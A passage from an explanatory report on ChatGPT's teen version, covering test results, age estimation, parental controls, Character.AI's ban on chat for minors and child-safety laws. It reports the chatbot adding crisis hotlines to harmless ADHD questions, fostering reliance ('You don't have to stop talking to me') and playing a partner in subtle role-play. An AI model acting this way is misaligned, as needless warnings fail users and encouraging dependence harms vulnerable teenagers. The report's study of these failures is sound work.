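These changes don't show that the teen version is worse overall. Chance could easily explain the fall from 77% to 74%, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The averages also combine subjects that changed in opposite directions. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for drugs.

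After the launch, more of ChatGPT's replies suggested talking to a trusted adult, and the replies were about half as long. Professionals who work with vulnerable young people generally want both changes, but they also want a chatbot to ask a question or two before it gives advice. Nearly all the replies contained a question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though none of the questions warranted them. A teenager who sees a hotline number every time she asks about concentrating in class may stop noticing it.

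#### Friendship and homework

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch, but it didn't always refuse subtler versions. When asked "Are you cheating on me?", it played the partner. It also still talked like a friend. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

The homework features depend almost entirely on the teenager's cooperation. With Study mode off, ChatGPT usually suggested turning it on but still completed the assignment in all 80 tests, compared with about 80% of tests before the launch. Parents can set hours when new chats start in Study mode, but a teen can switch it off by deleting one word from the message box. The tutor in the Turkish experiment protected students' learning by giving hints instead of answers, so a tutor with a "Show me the answer"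 button may not protect it.

### Finding out who is a child

Protections for teenagers work only if the company knows which users are teenagers. OpenAI doesn't verify ages, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). It relies on the age users state and on software that estimates their age from details such as what they discuss and when they are online. Adults whom the software mistakes for children can prove their age through an outside company.

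To test the software, the Youth AI Safety Institute's staff registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds. Writing like young teenagers, they sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Some prompts said the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version. A week may be too short for software that looks for habits to work, but it's hard to see why stating an age of 13 didn't prompt a check. For now, a child who wants the adult version may need only a false date of birth, and nobody knows how many children give one.

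Stricter software would identify more children but also mistake more adults for children. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are children and the software is right 90% of the time about both groups. It would identify 90 of the children and mistake 90 adults for children. With a billion users, 90 million adults would have to prove their age or accept a version made for teenagers.

Requiring everyone to show an identity document would lead to fewer mistakes, but it would create a record linking people's names to an app where they discuss their health, sex lives and worries. Many 13-year-olds and some adults have no suitable document.

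### What parents can control

ChatGPT's parental controls require both the parent and the teenager to opt in, and the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. Parents can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT won't open, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that teenagers can get round them by changing the device's time zone. A bigger problem may be that few parents use the controls. In *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, the institute says most families don't benefit from parental controls because they don't understand or adopt them. Only about half of American parents in Pew's survey thought their teen used chatbots.

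Parents who do pay attention may be looking for the wrong thing. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions, 139 from parenting communities and the rest from communities for teenagers. The parenting posts mentioned sexual content as a risk more often than the teenagers' posts did (47% versus 6%), and emotional support as a benefit less often (5% versus 27%).

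Berkane and colleagues suggest that parents notice problems that leave visible signs. Parents can see that their son is awake at 2 a.m., and they will notice a sexual message in his chat log. A conversation about a fight with a friend looks ordinary, even if he now has such conversations only with the chatbot. Content filters and age checks can't detect this reliance either.

Most of the parents' strategies were to restrict chatbot use (39% of parenting posts) or supervise it (37%). Only 3%, or about four posts, described using the chatbot together with the child. Parents who post on Reddit aren't typical, and worried parents are the most likely to post. Even so, asking a child to show how she uses a chatbot is free and doesn't depend on a company's software working.

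### Character.AI's ban on chat for minors

Character.AI went furthest. In late 2025 it limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ended these chats for them entirely by November 25. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters.

Whether the ban helped depends largely on what those users did next, and there's little evidence about that. Teenagers who moved from Character.AI to ChatGPT were probably safer, since general-purpose chatbots handled teenagers' crises much better than companion chatbots in the test by Brewster and colleagues. Those who started texting their classmates might have gained the most, while those who moved to a less careful companion app, or gave a false age and stayed, gained nothing.

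A sudden ban can also do harm because some people grieve for a lost companion, as Replika users did in 2023. Two AI therapy apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores in 2026 without warning users or referring them elsewhere, according to Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*. Character.AI's gradual limits were kinder, but nobody seems to have measured how its young users coped.

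Adults may also lose their companions, because Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and says in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it will shut down the platform if it finds no suitable buyer. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", so it is unclear whether losing its younger users was an important cause.

The bankruptcy also leaves unclear who will own millions of private conversations, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). The blogger Markus Brinsa writes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that a potential buyer has bid $10 million for the app, including users' old conversations. Deleting old chats would have prevented this problem but also destroyed evidence that families might need in court.

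### What the laws require

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, is the best-known American law on companion chatbots. As passed, it requires companies to:

- tell users that they are talking to AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referral to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
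- take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images from those minors.

People can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that injures them. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers users of all ages. It requires companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users who show them to crisis services, and tell all users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human.

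The three-hour reminder will reach few teenagers, since OpenAI says less than 2% use ChatGPT for that long without stopping. Those teenagers may need it most, but whether they get it depends on how a company counts continuous use. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT gave two break reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages, and none in three-hour sessions that testers split across several chats.

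From July 2027, companies must also report to California how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. The count will be useful but hard to interpret, because a company could raise it by giving a hotline number to everyone who asks about attention deficit disorder.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and how they limit children's use. The inquiry can inform later rules or lawsuits, but it doesn't require any company to change its product.

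Australia went further, with industry codes that were due to take effect in March 2026. They require chatbot services to keep children away from sexual material and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, in some cases by checking users' ages. Australia's separate ban on social media accounts for under-16s doesn't cover ordinary chatbots.

American states had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). A White House executive order of December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Common Sense Media warns that the order would stop states from passing chatbot safety laws, but that seems too strong, because an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and this one says that the federal law it proposes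 should leave child-safety rules alone.

### Bans, design duties and open access

People who want to keep children off chatbots until companies can show they are safe argue that society did the opposite with social media and regretted it. The paediatric surgeon Dana Suskind makes this argument to Huamani and Ortutay (2026) in *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*. She objects to releasing a technology to everyone before finding out whether it does harm.

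The argument for a ban is strongest for products with a poor record and few benefits, such as a companion app that plays a 13-year-old's boyfriend. It's weaker for general-purpose chatbots, because a ban would also stop a girl whose parents can't help her from getting an equation explained. Without strict age checks, a ban would also be easy to evade, and the children who evaded it would be using a version made for adults.

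Others want the law to make companies responsible for designing safe products. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues against relying on voluntary promises and for a duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. One advantage is that a safer model can protect children whose age the company doesn't know, for example by never discouraging any user from telling their family about suicidal thoughts.

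"Reasonable" is a vague standard, and a company that fears lawsuits may make its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all. Many professionals who work with vulnerable children think a bare refusal can make things worse. A duty of care would therefore need to count unhelpful refusals as failures too.

Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes bans and mandatory age verification. She says lawmakers are copying measures that didn't work for social media, and that a different law in each state would burden companies without protecting children. She prefers transparency, better parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Her warning about the drawbacks of age verification is sound, but parental controls are a weak substitute if most families don't use them. They also help children with absent or abusive parents the least.

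Free speech protections may limit what American states can do. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, because children have a right to receive ideas too. In 2025 it allowed Texas to require age checks on pornography sites. A law that bars chatbots from sexual role-play with children is therefore more likely to survive than one that keeps children from talking to chatbots altogether. Courts haven't settled how far the Constitution protects what a chatbot writes, but a minor's right to look for information doesn't depend on that. If a 15-year-old thinks he may be gay and can't ask anyone at home, an age check that requires a parent's permission could take away the only place he feels able to ask.
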